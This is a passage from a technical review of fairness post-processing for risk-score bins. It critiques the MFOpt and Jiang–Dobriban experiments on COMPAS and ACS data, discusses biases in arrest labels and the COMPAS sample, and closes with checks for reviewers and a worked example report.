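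### When only the fitting data include group membership

If a designer may use group membership to fit and test the bins but not to assign people, the safest option is to use the group data to choose one matrix for everyone. People with equal scores then have the same chance of landing in each bin, but the matrix can no longer raise one group's scores and lower the other's.

In the three-bin example, a shared matrix could eliminate the medium bin by moving 57 percent of its members to the low bin and 43 percent to the high bin. This would reduce the worst outcome-rate gap only from 0.10 to 0.09, compared with 0.05 using separate matrices, and would leave the judge with two bins instead of three. The designer may do better by using the group data to choose shared cut-offs, or by comparing several models and keeping the one with the smallest gaps.

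Another option is to predict each person's group from other features and weight the groups' rows by the predicted probabilities. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) outlines this extension for its own method and notes that it needs more data and that fairness depends on the group predictor's accuracy. Suppose a predictor in the three-bin example is right for 80 percent of each group, regardless of score or outcome, and the designer applies the group-specific plan to the predicted groups. The medium gap would fall from 0.10 to 0.075, half the planned improvement. If the predictor were right only 50 percent of the time, the gap would widen to 0.11. A designer who knows the predictor's error rate could compensate by solving for larger moves, but would lose more accuracy.

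The evidence on predicted groups is mixed. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework* tested both actual and predicted group membership and found that actual membership gave higher fairness in most cases because it identifies the groups better. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) cites earlier experiments in which improving a fairness measure for a proxy of the attribute also improved it for the true attribute. Neither result settles the legal question, since a system that infers race to adjust scores may still be adjusting them on the basis of race.

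*Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) presents a method that repairs data without using each person's group membership. It uses the attribute's distribution in the wider population, which could come from a separate research sample, such as one that a regulator supervises. This would fit the EU's conditions better than storing everyone's race, because only the research sample needs the sensitive field. The method handles only one attribute with two values, and it targets disparate impact, which concerns group shares. A designer who needs equal outcome rates in each bin would still have to test for them on data that include both group membership and outcomes.

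## What the experiments on COMPAS and ACS data show

Hsu and colleagues found that MFOpt narrowed all three kinds of gap between groups on census data while lowering AUC by less than 0.001. When Jiang and Dobriban capped four gaps in yes-or-no decisions, accuracy fell by 7 points on COMPAS and 10 on census income data. Both teams used ACS and COMPAS records and re-sorted people by group after training, but they measured different things, and one team's limits were much stricter than the other's. Both sets of results contain flaws.

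### MFOpt on held-out census data

The main test-set results for MFOpt cover six ACS tasks in western US states. In each of 20 trials, Hsu and colleagues split the records at random, tuned a random forest on one part and measured its gaps. They set the three tolerances to half of those gaps, solved for the transition matrices and applied them to the other part. They used 50 bins and expected assignment, which moves fractions of people between bins. The table gives averages before and after re-sorting. The poverty task, which is not on Ding and colleagues' list, appears from its name to concern income relative to the poverty line.

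| Task | AUC | Worst outcome-rate gap | Worst demographic gap | Worst equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.7183 → 0.7182 | 0.373 → 0.205 | 0.060 → 0.032 | 0.068 → 0.058 |
| Public coverage | 0.7932 → 0.7924 | 0.159 → 0.144 | 0.030 → 0.020 | 0.040 → 0.024 |
| Income | 0.8907 → 0.8902 | 0.199 → 0.151 | 0.017 → 0.013 | 0.036 → 0.023 |
| Mobility | 0.7413 → 0.7412 | 0.197 → 0.174 | 0.018 → 0.015 | 0.047 → 0.033 |
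| Travel time | 0.7439 → 0.7437 | 0.174 → 0.148 | 0.031 → 0.021 | 0.040 → 0.027 |
| Poverty | 0.8319 → 0.8316 | 0.131 → 0.117 | 0.025 → 0.015 | 0.040 → 0.023 |

The loss of AUC is far smaller than the variation between random splits, which is up to 0.004, but it is real, since it recurs within the splits. The reported p-values imply that AUC fell in all 20 trials on the income, poverty and coverage tasks, in 19 on travel time, in at least 16 on insurance and in at least 14 on mobility.

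AUC falls so little because short moves hardly disturb a ranking. Suppose risk rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 50 equal bins, and a tenth of the $N$ people each move three bins. Each mover passes about 6 percent of the population, so roughly $0.006N^2$ pairs of people change order. Reversing a pair costs AUC in proportion to the difference between the two risks, which averages about 0.03 here. The expected loss is

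$$\frac{0.006 \times 0.03}{0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.0007 ,$$

where the denominator is the share of people with the outcome times the share without it. That is about the size of the largest loss in the table. A small loss of AUC is therefore what one should expect from any plan that moves a minority of people a few bins, whether or not the plan achieves much parity.

The largest reduction in any gap on the test data was 47 percent, for the demographic gap on the insurance task. Outcome-rate gaps were the hardest to reduce, falling by 15 percent or less on four of the six tasks. The smallest remaining outcome-rate gap is 0.117. On the insurance task, which probably concerns people who buy a policy directly, the groups' outcome rates still differ by about 20 percentage points in one bin.

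Part of the measured improvement may come from expected assignment itself. Suppose a new bin takes half of its members from its own old bin and a quarter from each neighbour, as fractions of people. The chance errors in the three old outcome rates then partly cancel, and the error that remains has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 0.61$$

times the original. Gaps that come from chance would shrink by about 39 percent under any such matrix, including one that took no account of fairness. An agency that moves whole people does not get this averaging. Hsu and colleagues did not test a matrix that ignores fairness for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. It matters most where the bins hold few members of one group.

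These tests do not include COMPAS. MFOpt's only reported result on it comes from the solver comparison, which uses training records, so the paper does not show how well a 50-bin plan for COMPAS performs on new defendants.

### The comparison with two earlier methods

Hsu and colleagues also compared MFOpt with two published methods. Ashkan Rezaei and colleagues' 2020 method trains a logistic regression that is robust to errors in the data and limits the gap in true positive rates. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues' 2017 method randomly re-sorts a finished model's scores so that they stay calibrated while a weighted mix of the error rates becomes equal. The comparison with Rezaei's method used ACSMobility in five western states, and the comparison with Pleiss's used the poverty task in 14 eastern states. Hsu and colleagues set each of MFOpt's tolerances to half the random forest's gap or half the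 rival method's gap, whichever was smaller. This time they assigned people by random draw. The table gives test-set averages.

| | Mobility: forest | Mobility: Rezaei | Mobility: MFOpt | Poverty: forest | Poverty: Pleiss | Poverty: MFOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.747 | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| Outcome-rate gap | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.147 | 0.415 | 0.155 |
| Demographic gap | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
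| Equalized-odds gap | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

MFOpt has the best AUC of the three fairness methods and the smallest gaps in nearly every row. But the comparison with Rezaei's method is uneven, because that method fits a logistic regression while MFOpt starts from a tuned random forest. The table doesn't include an unconstrained logistic regression, so it is unclear how much of the 0.085 difference in AUC comes from the fairness constraint and how much from the weaker model. According to the paper's text, Rezaei's method has a smaller equalized-odds gap than the forest, but in the table its gap is slightly larger.

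Pleiss's method is designed to keep each group calibrated, so it should not produce an outcome-rate gap of 0.415. The standard deviation between trials is 0.154, so a few bins with little data may be responsible, or the forest's scores may have been poorly calibrated to begin with. MFOpt did not reduce the outcome-rate gap here either. The gap rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.155, but this change is well within the variation between trials.

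The appendix gives the same comparison on training data, but its results for Rezaei's method match the test results to the last digit in all 12 averages and all 12 error margins. One set must be a copy of the other. The AUC of 0.747 suggests that both are test results. It is close to the 0.741 that the forest scored on held-out mobility data and well below the 0.797 that MFOpt's bins scored on training data in the solver comparison, though the sets of states may differ.

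The training block for Pleiss's method differs from its test block. The outcome-rate gap on the training data was 0.141 before MFOpt and 0.132 after, though the tolerance should have been about 0.07. If these really are training figures, the plan missed its target even on the data used to compute it, so differences between training and new data cannot be the only cause. The random draws explain some of the miss, and solver runs that ended without a valid plan could explain more.

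### What the trade-off table adds

To show the trade-offs between parities, Hsu and colleagues solved MFOpt for many combinations of tolerances on the insurance task. They kept the combinations that no other combination beat on every measure. From a chosen starting point, they looked for another point that was worse on one measure, better on a second and no worse on the other two.

| Give up | To improve | AUC | Demographic tolerance | Equalized-odds tolerance | Outcome-rate tolerance |
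|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | | 0.7434 | 0.0123 | 0.0180 | 0.0123 |
| AUC | outcome rates | 0.7422 | 0.0123 | 0.0180 | 0.0067 |
| Demographic parity | outcome rates | 0.7436 | 0.0152 | 0.0123 | 0.0067 |
| Equalized odds | demographic parity | 0.7436 | 0.0152 | 0.0123 | 0.0060 |

In the second row, giving up 0.0012 of AUC nearly halves the outcome-rate tolerance. Moving from the starting point to the last row improves equalized odds and worsens demographic parity, the reverse of the trade in that row's label. The last row's numbers are almost the same as those in the row above, so it is probably a copying error. The search found no suitable point for three other trades, including giving up AUC for a smaller demographic gap. Such trades may still be possible, since the search may have missed them because of its coarse grid of seven values per tolerance or its local solver.

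The table also understates the gaps that new people would face. Its outcome-rate tolerance of 0.0123 is a limit on the solver. On held-out insurance data, the gap after re-sorting was 0.205, about 17 times as large. The two figures come from different runs, but a designer who showed stakeholders only the table would promise far more parity than the method achieved in the tests.

Hsu and colleagues suggest using the same maps to choose between models. For each model, the designer drops the points whose AUC is too low and measures how far the nearest remaining point is from zero on all three tolerances. The designer then chooses the model with the shortest distance. The paper gives no worked example. The rule adds the squares of the tolerances, so it treats 0.03 in outcome rates and 0.03 in group shares as equally serious, although the second is far looser with 50 bins. A designer could first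 divide each tolerance by the largest gap acceptable for that parity.

### Four gaps capped at once

Jiang and Dobriban tested their method, which first chooses target error rates, on COMPAS and ACSIncome. They trained a small neural network on 30 percent of the records, fitted every fairness method on another 35 percent and measured results on the rest, repeating this with 50 random seeds. The COMPAS sample has 5,278 Black and white defendants. For ACSIncome, they grouped people either by sex or into five racial groups.

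The first experiment set a cap of 0.05 on each of the gaps between groups in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and outcome rates among the selected. It did not cap the gap in outcome rates among the rejected. The table gives the COMPAS results. The "best possible" row comes from a search that used the test labels, so it shows the highest accuracy that any re-sorting of the same scores could reach under the caps.

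| COMPAS | Accuracy | Selection gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Outcome gap, selected | Outcome gap, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Best possible | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Jiang and Dobriban | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| MFOpt, two bins | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
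| Demographic parity only | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

At the base rates in ProPublica's two-year file, predicting that nobody reoffends would be right about 54 percent of the time. The network's accuracy of 68 percent is 14 points higher, and the caps remove half of that gain. Giving the search the test labels recovers only one more point. A better model might do better, because the search can only rearrange the scores it is given.

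The caps probably lower accuracy by making the rule select very few people. The odds formula implies that equal outcome rates among the selected require a higher ratio of true to false positive rates in the group with the lower base rate. When the rates are small, this ratio can differ greatly between groups while the differences in the rates stay within a cap of 0.05.

With base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, a rule could flag 24 percent of reoffenders in both groups, along with 8 percent of Black and 4.9 percent of white defendants who do not reoffend. The outcome rate among the flagged would then be 76 percent in both groups, every capped gap would be below 0.04, and overall accuracy would be 61 percent. A rule that flags 62 percent of reoffenders in both groups could reach 69 percent accuracy, with equal outcome rates of 68 percent among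 the flagged. But it would also have to flag 30 percent of Black and 18 percent of white defendants who do not reoffend, and the selection gap would be 11 points. These rates are invented, but the first rule's accuracy is very close to what Jiang and Dobriban measured. They do not report how many people their rule selects.

Much of the difference between the groups shifts to the gap in outcome rates among the rejected, which was not capped. On ACSIncome with five racial groups, this gap grew from 0.08 to 0.23, so a low-risk label corresponds to quite different outcome rates in different groups.

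Results vary widely on other data and with other caps. The second set of caps in the table below limits the gap between groups to 0.10 for true positive rates, outcome rates among the selected, and outcome rates among the rejected.

| Data | Caps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, two racial groups | four gaps, 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ACSIncome, men and women | four gaps, 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
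| ACSIncome, five racial groups | four gaps, 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS, two racial groups | three gaps, 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ACSIncome, men and women | three gaps, 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ACSIncome, five racial groups | three gaps, 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The loss of accuracy depends mainly on how far the caps are below the model's initial gaps. Between men and women, the initial gaps in outcome rates were 0.05 and 0.06, already within the looser caps. Only the true positive gap had to fall, from 0.14 to 0.10, and this caused no measurable loss of accuracy. Across the five racial groups, the true positive gap started at 0.25 and the outcome gap among the selected at 0.23, so the same caps required much larger reductions. They also raised the gap in false positive rates, which that experiment did not cap, from 0.09 to 0.57.

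Two details of the reporting make the method look somewhat better than it is. Jiang and Dobriban count a cap as met when the average gap is within two standard deviations of it, so the outcome gap of 0.07 passes a cap of 0.05. They also report that the method changes only 6 percent of decisions on COMPAS and 3 percent on ACSIncome, but they compare its decisions with those made by each group's new cut-offs, not with the original model's. By this measure, the method that imposes only demographic parity changes no decisions, even though it must have changed many of the original model's to cut the selection gap on COMPAS from 0.28 to 0.06.

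### Why MFOpt did so badly in the second test

With two bins, MFOpt lost 5 points of accuracy on COMPAS and barely narrowed the gaps. On ACSIncome with men and women as the groups, its accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.74 while the selection gap widened from 0.17 to 0.20. The gaps were just as large on the fitting data, so they did not come from applying the plan to new people. Jiang and Dobriban did not report MFOpt results for five groups.

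They say MFOpt with two bins cannot reach the best error rates because it puts each group's cut-off at that group's median score and can only flip labels from there. The restriction is real, but it doesn't explain the selection gap of 0.26. If half of each group started above the cut-off, the gap would be zero before any labels were flipped. The gap must then come from the transition matrices, or the cut-offs were not at the group medians.

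A more basic problem is that the task they gave MFOpt may have had no solution. MFOpt applies predictive rate parity to every bin, and with two bins that includes the rejected, whose outcome rates Jiang and Dobriban's own method leaves free. For groups with base rates $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, let $\mu$ be the share selected and $p$ and $q$ the outcome rates among the selected and the rejected. Then

$$\pi_2-\pi_1 = (\mu_2-\mu_1)(p_1-q_1) + \mu_2(p_2-p_1) + (1-\mu_2)(q_2-q_1) .$$

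If the gaps in $\mu$, $p$ and $q$ are all at most $\varepsilon$ and $p_1$ is above $q_1$, the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon(1+p_1-q_1)$, which cannot exceed $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the base rates could differ by at most 10 points, and by that much only if the decisions separated people perfectly. With a realistic $p_1-q_1$ of 0.3, the limit is 6.5 points. The base rates in ProPublica's two-year file differ by 12 points, so no yes-or-no rule could meet MFOpt's constraints on such data at that tolerance.

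Jiang and Dobriban also mention that the solver sometimes returned a matrix whose rows did not sum to one, and that they rescaled the rows to get a usable classifier. This could happen if the problem had no solution, or if the code follows the misprinted row-sum constraint described earlier. Rescaling changes the planned shares, so the resulting classifier no longer satisfies the parity constraints. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about MFOpt with 50 bins. Its finding about accuracy is better supported, because the "best possible" figures do not depend on MFOpt.

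### Why the two papers disagree

Much of the difference comes from the choice of measure. Hsu and colleagues report AUC but not accuracy, while Jiang and Dobriban report accuracy but not AUC. AUC averages over every pair of people, so short moves barely change it. Accuracy falls whenever someone crosses the cut-off and the original decision was more likely to be right. In the three-bin example of a single move, a loss of 0.005 in AUC came with a loss of 3 points of accuracy for a judge who acts on both upper bins. So an AUC loss of 0.0008 on the coverage task doesn't guarantee that decisions based on the new bins are as accurate as before.

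The parity limits also differ greatly in strictness, partly because some apply to each bin and others to a total across bins. On the income task, MFOpt's largest demographic gap in any of 50 bins was 0.013. Gaps in group shares can add up across bins, so 25 gaps of that size could make a 31-point difference between the shares of two groups that score above the middle of the scale. A cap of 0.05 on the total, the kind of limit Jiang and Dobriban set, can therefore be stricter. They also required the selection gap on COMPAS to fall by more than four fifths, whereas Hsu and colleagues aimed to halve each gap and usually reduced it by less.

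More bins let an optimizer make smaller adjustments. With 50 bins, it can move a few people to a neighbouring bin with nearly the same outcome rate, but with two bins every move reverses a decision. Jiang and Dobriban's method lessens this problem by choosing new cut-offs for each group, but the decision is still binary.

### The claim of negligible trade-offs

In 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was negligible in machine learning for public policy. A year later, Hsu and colleagues presented their own results as support for that finding. They also argued that trade-offs between different definitions of fairness can be negligible, and their evidence was that all three gaps fell together on all six census tasks.

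The 2021 claim still fits the evidence when a designer imposes one parity constraint on a reasonably accurate model. In Jiang and Dobriban's tests, imposing only demographic parity lowered accuracy by about one point on both COMPAS and ACSIncome. In Benger and Ligett's tests, making yes-or-no decisions satisfy exact predictive parity lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

The result extends to several parities only for modest reductions from a large starting gap. In those cases, some of the gaps probably come from errors in the scores, which a designer can fix without giving anything up. At stricter settings, the parities conflict. On ACSIncome, the demographic-parity method that lowered accuracy by one point also widened the gap in outcome rates among the selected, from 0.05 to 0.14 between men and women and from 0.23 to 0.35 across the five racial groups.

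## Checking a finished set of bins

A set of bins can meet every tolerance on held-out records and still treat a group unfairly, because the parity gaps are calculated only from counts. Those counts don't show which people share a bin, what the recorded outcome measures, whether the rates hold on other data, or what happens to people whose bin changes. A reviewer should check these in that order, since an early failure makes the later numbers hard to interpret.

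### Look inside each bin

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that scores applicants by zip code alone. Such a bank can pass every test on outcome rates. In an invented example, every applicant in area A has a 10 percent risk of default. In area B, half the applicants have a 10 percent risk and the other half, who have lower incomes, have a 50 percent risk, for an average of 30 percent. The bank ignores income, gives everyone in an area the same score and lends at scores below 20 percent.

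| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Area A, score 10%: people (defaults) | 200 (20) | 800 (80) |
| Area B, score 30%: people (defaults) | 800 (240) | 200 (60) |
| People whose own risk is 10% | 600 | 900 |
| Share of these the bank refuses | 67% | 11% |
| AUC using zip code | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| AUC using zip code and income | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The bank refuses two thirds of the Black applicants who would be good customers, even though both bins contain both groups, the default rates match exactly, and the bins are in order.

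*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives a pretrial version, in which the designer ignores information about the favoured group instead. Suppose 20 percent of Black and 20 percent of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone above 30 percent risk. The designer sorts Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent but labels every white defendant 20 percent. If 40, 40 and 20 percent of Black defendants fall at those three levels, their average risk is still 20 percent. The court then detains a fifth of Black defendants and no white defendants, although the 20 percent bin has perfect parity. The overlap condition would expose the problem here, because the outer bins have no white members, but the bank's bins meet that condition as well.

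A reviewer can't tell from scores and outcomes alone whether this has happened, and needs the features too. The 2017 paper adds random noise to one group's true risks and refits the scores. The new scores are calibrated and bunched around the group's average, and they look just like scores from data that really were poor.

A reviewer who has the features can fit an ordinary model to everything on record and compare its AUC with that of the bins, separately for each group. In the bank example, AUC rises by 0.17 for Black applicants and by 0.02 for white applicants. An uneven gain like this is the sign of failure. On the Broward County data, a standard regression reached an AUC of 0.75 for violent reoffending, against 0.73 for COMPAS, so COMPAS had left some information unused. The paper reports no known evidence that any organisation has ignored information on purpose.

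Re-sorted bins need another check because post-processing itself mixes people of different risk. In the earlier single-move example, group 2's medium bin ends up with 300 people at 45 percent and 100 at 20 percent. For each group, the reviewer should list the outcome rate by old bin inside every new bin. Parity requires some spread in these rates, but spread that affects only one group, right next to the cut-off, has the same effect as the bank's scoring.

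Another quick test needs no features. If everyone faces the same cut-offs on accurate risk estimates, a group's outcome rate in one bin cannot be lower than another group's rate in the bin below. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use this to show that coarse deciles alone can't explain why women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five.

### Question the outcome label

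Every rate in the table is based on the recorded outcome, which for COMPAS is a new arrest, while the judge cares about a new crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, measured how often a crime leads to an arrest. They used 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim, each of them Black or white.

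| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Suppose 21 percent of each group in some bin are arrested again, so the measured gap is zero. If each reoffender commits one such offence, the overall arrest rates imply that 37.5 percent of the white members and 50 percent of the Black members reoffended. The true figures would differ, because some victims never call the police and some people reoffend several times, but this gap in reoffending is about four times a tolerance of 0.03. For drug offences, the error is in the opposite direction. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offences are substantially more likely to be arrested than white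 people who do. The bias in a label that counts any new arrest therefore depends on the mix of offences.

A single correction factor for each race would not fix this. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault is 20 points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, but most of that difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, where 89 percent of recorded offenders were Black, 26 percent of cases led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57 percent were Black, 54 percent of cases did. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The reviewer can recompute the gaps under several plausible arrest rates for each area, and should distrust bins that stay within tolerance only when arrest is assumed to be equally likely everywhere.

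The sample can be wrong as well as the label. ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so only people screened by 1 April 2014 had two full years of records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that ProPublica kept people screened after that date if they had reoffended but dropped them if they had not. The two-year file therefore includes 998 extra reoffenders beyond the 2,253 who belong there, which raises its reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The next table counts medium and high scores together as high, as ProPublica did.

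| | Black defendants: original → corrected | White defendants: original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate, high scores | 63% → 55% | 59% → 49% |
| Reoffending rate, low scores | 35% → 27% | 29% → 22% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% → 44.8% | 23.5% → 23.5% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds, because false positive rates depend only on people who did not reoffend. The gap in outcome rates among high scorers grows from about 4 points to 6. The extra reoffenders had nearly the same scores as the others, so removing them multiplies the odds of reoffending in each bin by about 2,253/3,251, or 0.69. A published rate of 60 percent becomes about 51 percent. Counting outcomes by screening date would have revealed the error, since every person in the file screened after 1 April 2014 is a reoffender.

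The COMPAS data have other defects that recounting cannot fix. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the records do not clearly show who was detained before trial, and a person in jail has little chance to reoffend. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) found numerous measurement biases and errors in similar pretrial datasets. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) objects to errors in defendants' recorded race and racial bias in the features, among other problems, and uses the data only for a technical comparison with earlier results. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) examines whether recidivism models measure anything beyond youth. A reviewer can test for this by ranking people by age alone. If that ranking has nearly the same AUC as the bins, the bins add little information beyond age.

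The ACS labels raise a different problem because they are survey answers about a person's present situation. ACSPublicCoverage records who already has public insurance, so people who qualify but never enrolled count as negatives. Suppose half of each of two groups qualify, but 90 percent of qualifying people enrol in the first group and only 60 percent in the second. The recorded outcome rates are then 45 and 30 percent. Bins with perfect predictive rate parity on this label would tend to put a smaller share of the second group in the high bin, although a larger share of that group needs help enrolling. ACSIncome is less of a problem, but no actual decision depends on its 50,000-dollar threshold, and moving the threshold changes every group's base rate and therefore every gap.

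### Test on other places, years and subgroups

Hsu and colleagues, Jiang and Dobriban, and Benger and Ligett all split their ACS records at random, so the people they tested on came from the same places and years as the people they fitted on. This is rarely true in practice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that courts across the United States use the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which is based on data on 452 defendants from Ohio. The Public Safety Assessment, a newer tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Even local data can go out of date, because courts often adopt a risk tool as part of a bail reform that changes which defendants come before a judge.

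The same behaviour can produce very different labels in different states. In the data of Fogliato and colleagues, fewer than 35 percent of simple assaults in Arkansas led to an arrest, compared with 82 percent in Vermont. If 40 percent of the people in a bin each commit one such assault, about 14 percent of the bin would be arrested in Arkansas and 33 percent in Vermont. Some of the difference may come from how police agencies report cases, but differences in reporting would also distort a risk score.

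Which properties of the bins fail depends on what changes. In the first invented table, the low, medium and high bins have outcome rates of 10, 40 and 70 percent in both groups. If group 2's base rate in a new state is 40 percent instead of 28, and the distribution over the bins stays the same both for its members with the outcome and for those without it, the odds of the outcome in each of group 2's bins rise by a factor of 1.71, as do the group's overall odds.

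| Bin | Group 1 | Group 2, old state | Group 2, new state | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 16% | 0.06 |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 53% | 0.13 |
| High | 70% | 70% | 80% | 0.10 |

Predictive rate parity held exactly in the old state and fails in every bin of the new one, while the equalized-odds gaps don't change. If each score still corresponds to the same outcome rate but a group's members move up or down the scale, the groups' outcome rates stay nearly equal, at least in narrow bins, and the other two gaps change.

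Such shifts are common in the ACS data. When Ding and colleagues trained models on one state and tested them on others, accuracy and fairness varied unpredictably, and correcting a model for equalized odds in its training state did not ensure small gaps elsewhere. Results can also differ between overlapping slices of the data. In two of Hsu and colleagues' experiments on ACSMobility in western states, the random forest had almost the same AUC, but its worst outcome-rate gap was nearly twice as large in one as in the other. Part of that difference may be chance, but a stable AUC is still no evidence of stable gaps.

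The reviewer should apply the finished transition matrix, unchanged, to the most recent year and to each state or county where officials will use the bins. Solving for a new matrix on the new data would hide any failure. The reviewer should run the same test on subgroups that the constraints ignored, such as Black women when the groups were defined by race alone. The matrix does not transfer if the bins are out of order or if a gap between groups exceeds the tolerance by more than sampling noise can explain.

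### Ask whether the adjustment helps anyone

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that better results on benchmark data may rarely lead to improvements in practice. A study of college early-warning systems shows one way this happens. These systems predict which students will not finish, so that advisers can contact them. The vendor usually keeps the model closed, and the college can adjust little except its output. The college is then in the same position as anyone who re-sorts finished scores.

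In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a substitute of the same type. They trained it on half the records, calibrated it on a quarter and kept the last quarter, 42,138 students, as the test set. The calibrated model had an AUC of 0.863. The researchers then treated it as a closed model and applied six after-the-fact fairness methods, each to one attribute at a time.

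The table gives the results when the groups were domestic and international students. A "miss" is a student who did not finish but whom the model predicted would succeed, so no adviser gets in touch.

| Method | What it does | Predictions changed | Predicted to succeed, domestic / international | Non-finishers missed, domestic / international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | | | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
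| GetFair | finds one new cut-off for everyone | 942 | 79.4% / 91.6% | 49.9% / 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | recalibrates each group separately | 0 | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| Reject option | changes uncertain predictions by group | 1,141 | 71.3% / 92.1% | 38.4% / 58.2% |
| Modification with bias scores | flips predictions with a high bias score | 76 | 75.6% / 91.2% | 43.8% / 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation | replaces predictions that a second model marks as biased | 706 | 75.6% / 95.6% | 43.8% / 77.3% |
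| Group-balanced thresholds | aims for 50% predicted success in each group | 15,485 | 47.0% / 43.6% | 16.4% / 8.7% |

Reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap they were meant to close. McConvey and colleagues had coded them to favour the smaller group, assuming it was the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them than of other students. All 706 predictions that bias mitigation changed were for international students. The rates in the table imply that about 580 of those students did not finish, yet they no longer appeared on the advisers' lists.

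When McConvey and colleagues reran both methods to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, reject option narrowed the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 points but missed 49.9 percent of domestic non-finishers, up from 43.8 percent. Bias mitigation changed nothing. Favouring the group with the lower predicted rate isn't obviously right either. The table implies that about 84 percent of international students finished, against 66 percent of domestic students, so much of the gap in predictions reflects a real difference in the records.

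The results for gender show how a better fairness measure can hide worse service to students. Modification with bias scores cut the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 0.035 to 0.003 by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of non-finishers missed rose from 56 to 84 percent among women and from 41 to 73 percent among men. Of the 4,842 changed predictions, about 1,450 corrected a mistake, while roughly 3,400 wrongly predicted success for a student who did not finish. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, meaning that the measures on a dashboard improve while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse.

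Group-balanced thresholds missed few non-finishers but flagged more than half of all students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 to contact in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues consider this unworkable. That is fair if advisers have to meet each student, but flagging half of them might be the best option if an email is enough.

The study covers one college and a substitute model, and the team adapted several of the methods, so its results are weak evidence of how the published versions perform. The team also could not observe whether contact with an adviser helps a student finish. The study is stronger evidence that a small coding choice can reverse the effect of a fairness method, and that the reversal is easy to miss unless someone counts errors by group. A reviewer of re-sorted bins should count errors by group among everyone who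 changed bins. The adjustment has failed if a gap narrows mainly because more people in either group are put in a bin that doesn't suit them.

### Report the result

The example below is a completed report for the three-bin plan solved by hand earlier, which had a tolerance of 0.05 for outcome rates. It shows one possible lottery draw, so the counts of people are whole numbers. The first part lists the new bins with 95 percent Wilson intervals, which work well in small samples.

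| Bin after re-sorting | Group 1: people | Group 1: outcome rate (interval) | Group 2: people | Group 2: outcome rate (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 15.0% (12–18) | 267 | 19.9% (16–25) |
| Medium | 333 | 37.5% (33–43) | 333 | 42.6% (37–48) |
| High | 167 | 59.9% (52–67) | 400 | 63.8% (59–68) |

The gap in the medium bin is 5.1 points, just over the 5-point tolerance, with a margin of error of about 7 points. A sample of 333 people per group is too small to tell whether the true gap is within the tolerance.

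The second part compares the bins before and after. The judge in this example acts only on the high bin, so the accuracy row uses that cut-off. For comparison, predicting no for everyone would be right 62.5 percent of the time. The last two rows apply the error count from the early-warning study. Of the 33 people who moved down, 20 have the outcome, and of the 33 who moved up, 26 do not. The plan therefore moves 46 of these 66 people in the wrong direction for their actual outcome, so AUC, Brier score and accuracy all get slightly worse.

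| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome-rate gap (predictive rate parity) | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| Worst gap in group shares (demographic parity) | 0.200 | 0.233 |
| Worst equalized-odds gap | 0.171 | 0.233 |
| AUC | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Accuracy at the cut-off in use | 70.0% | 69.7% |
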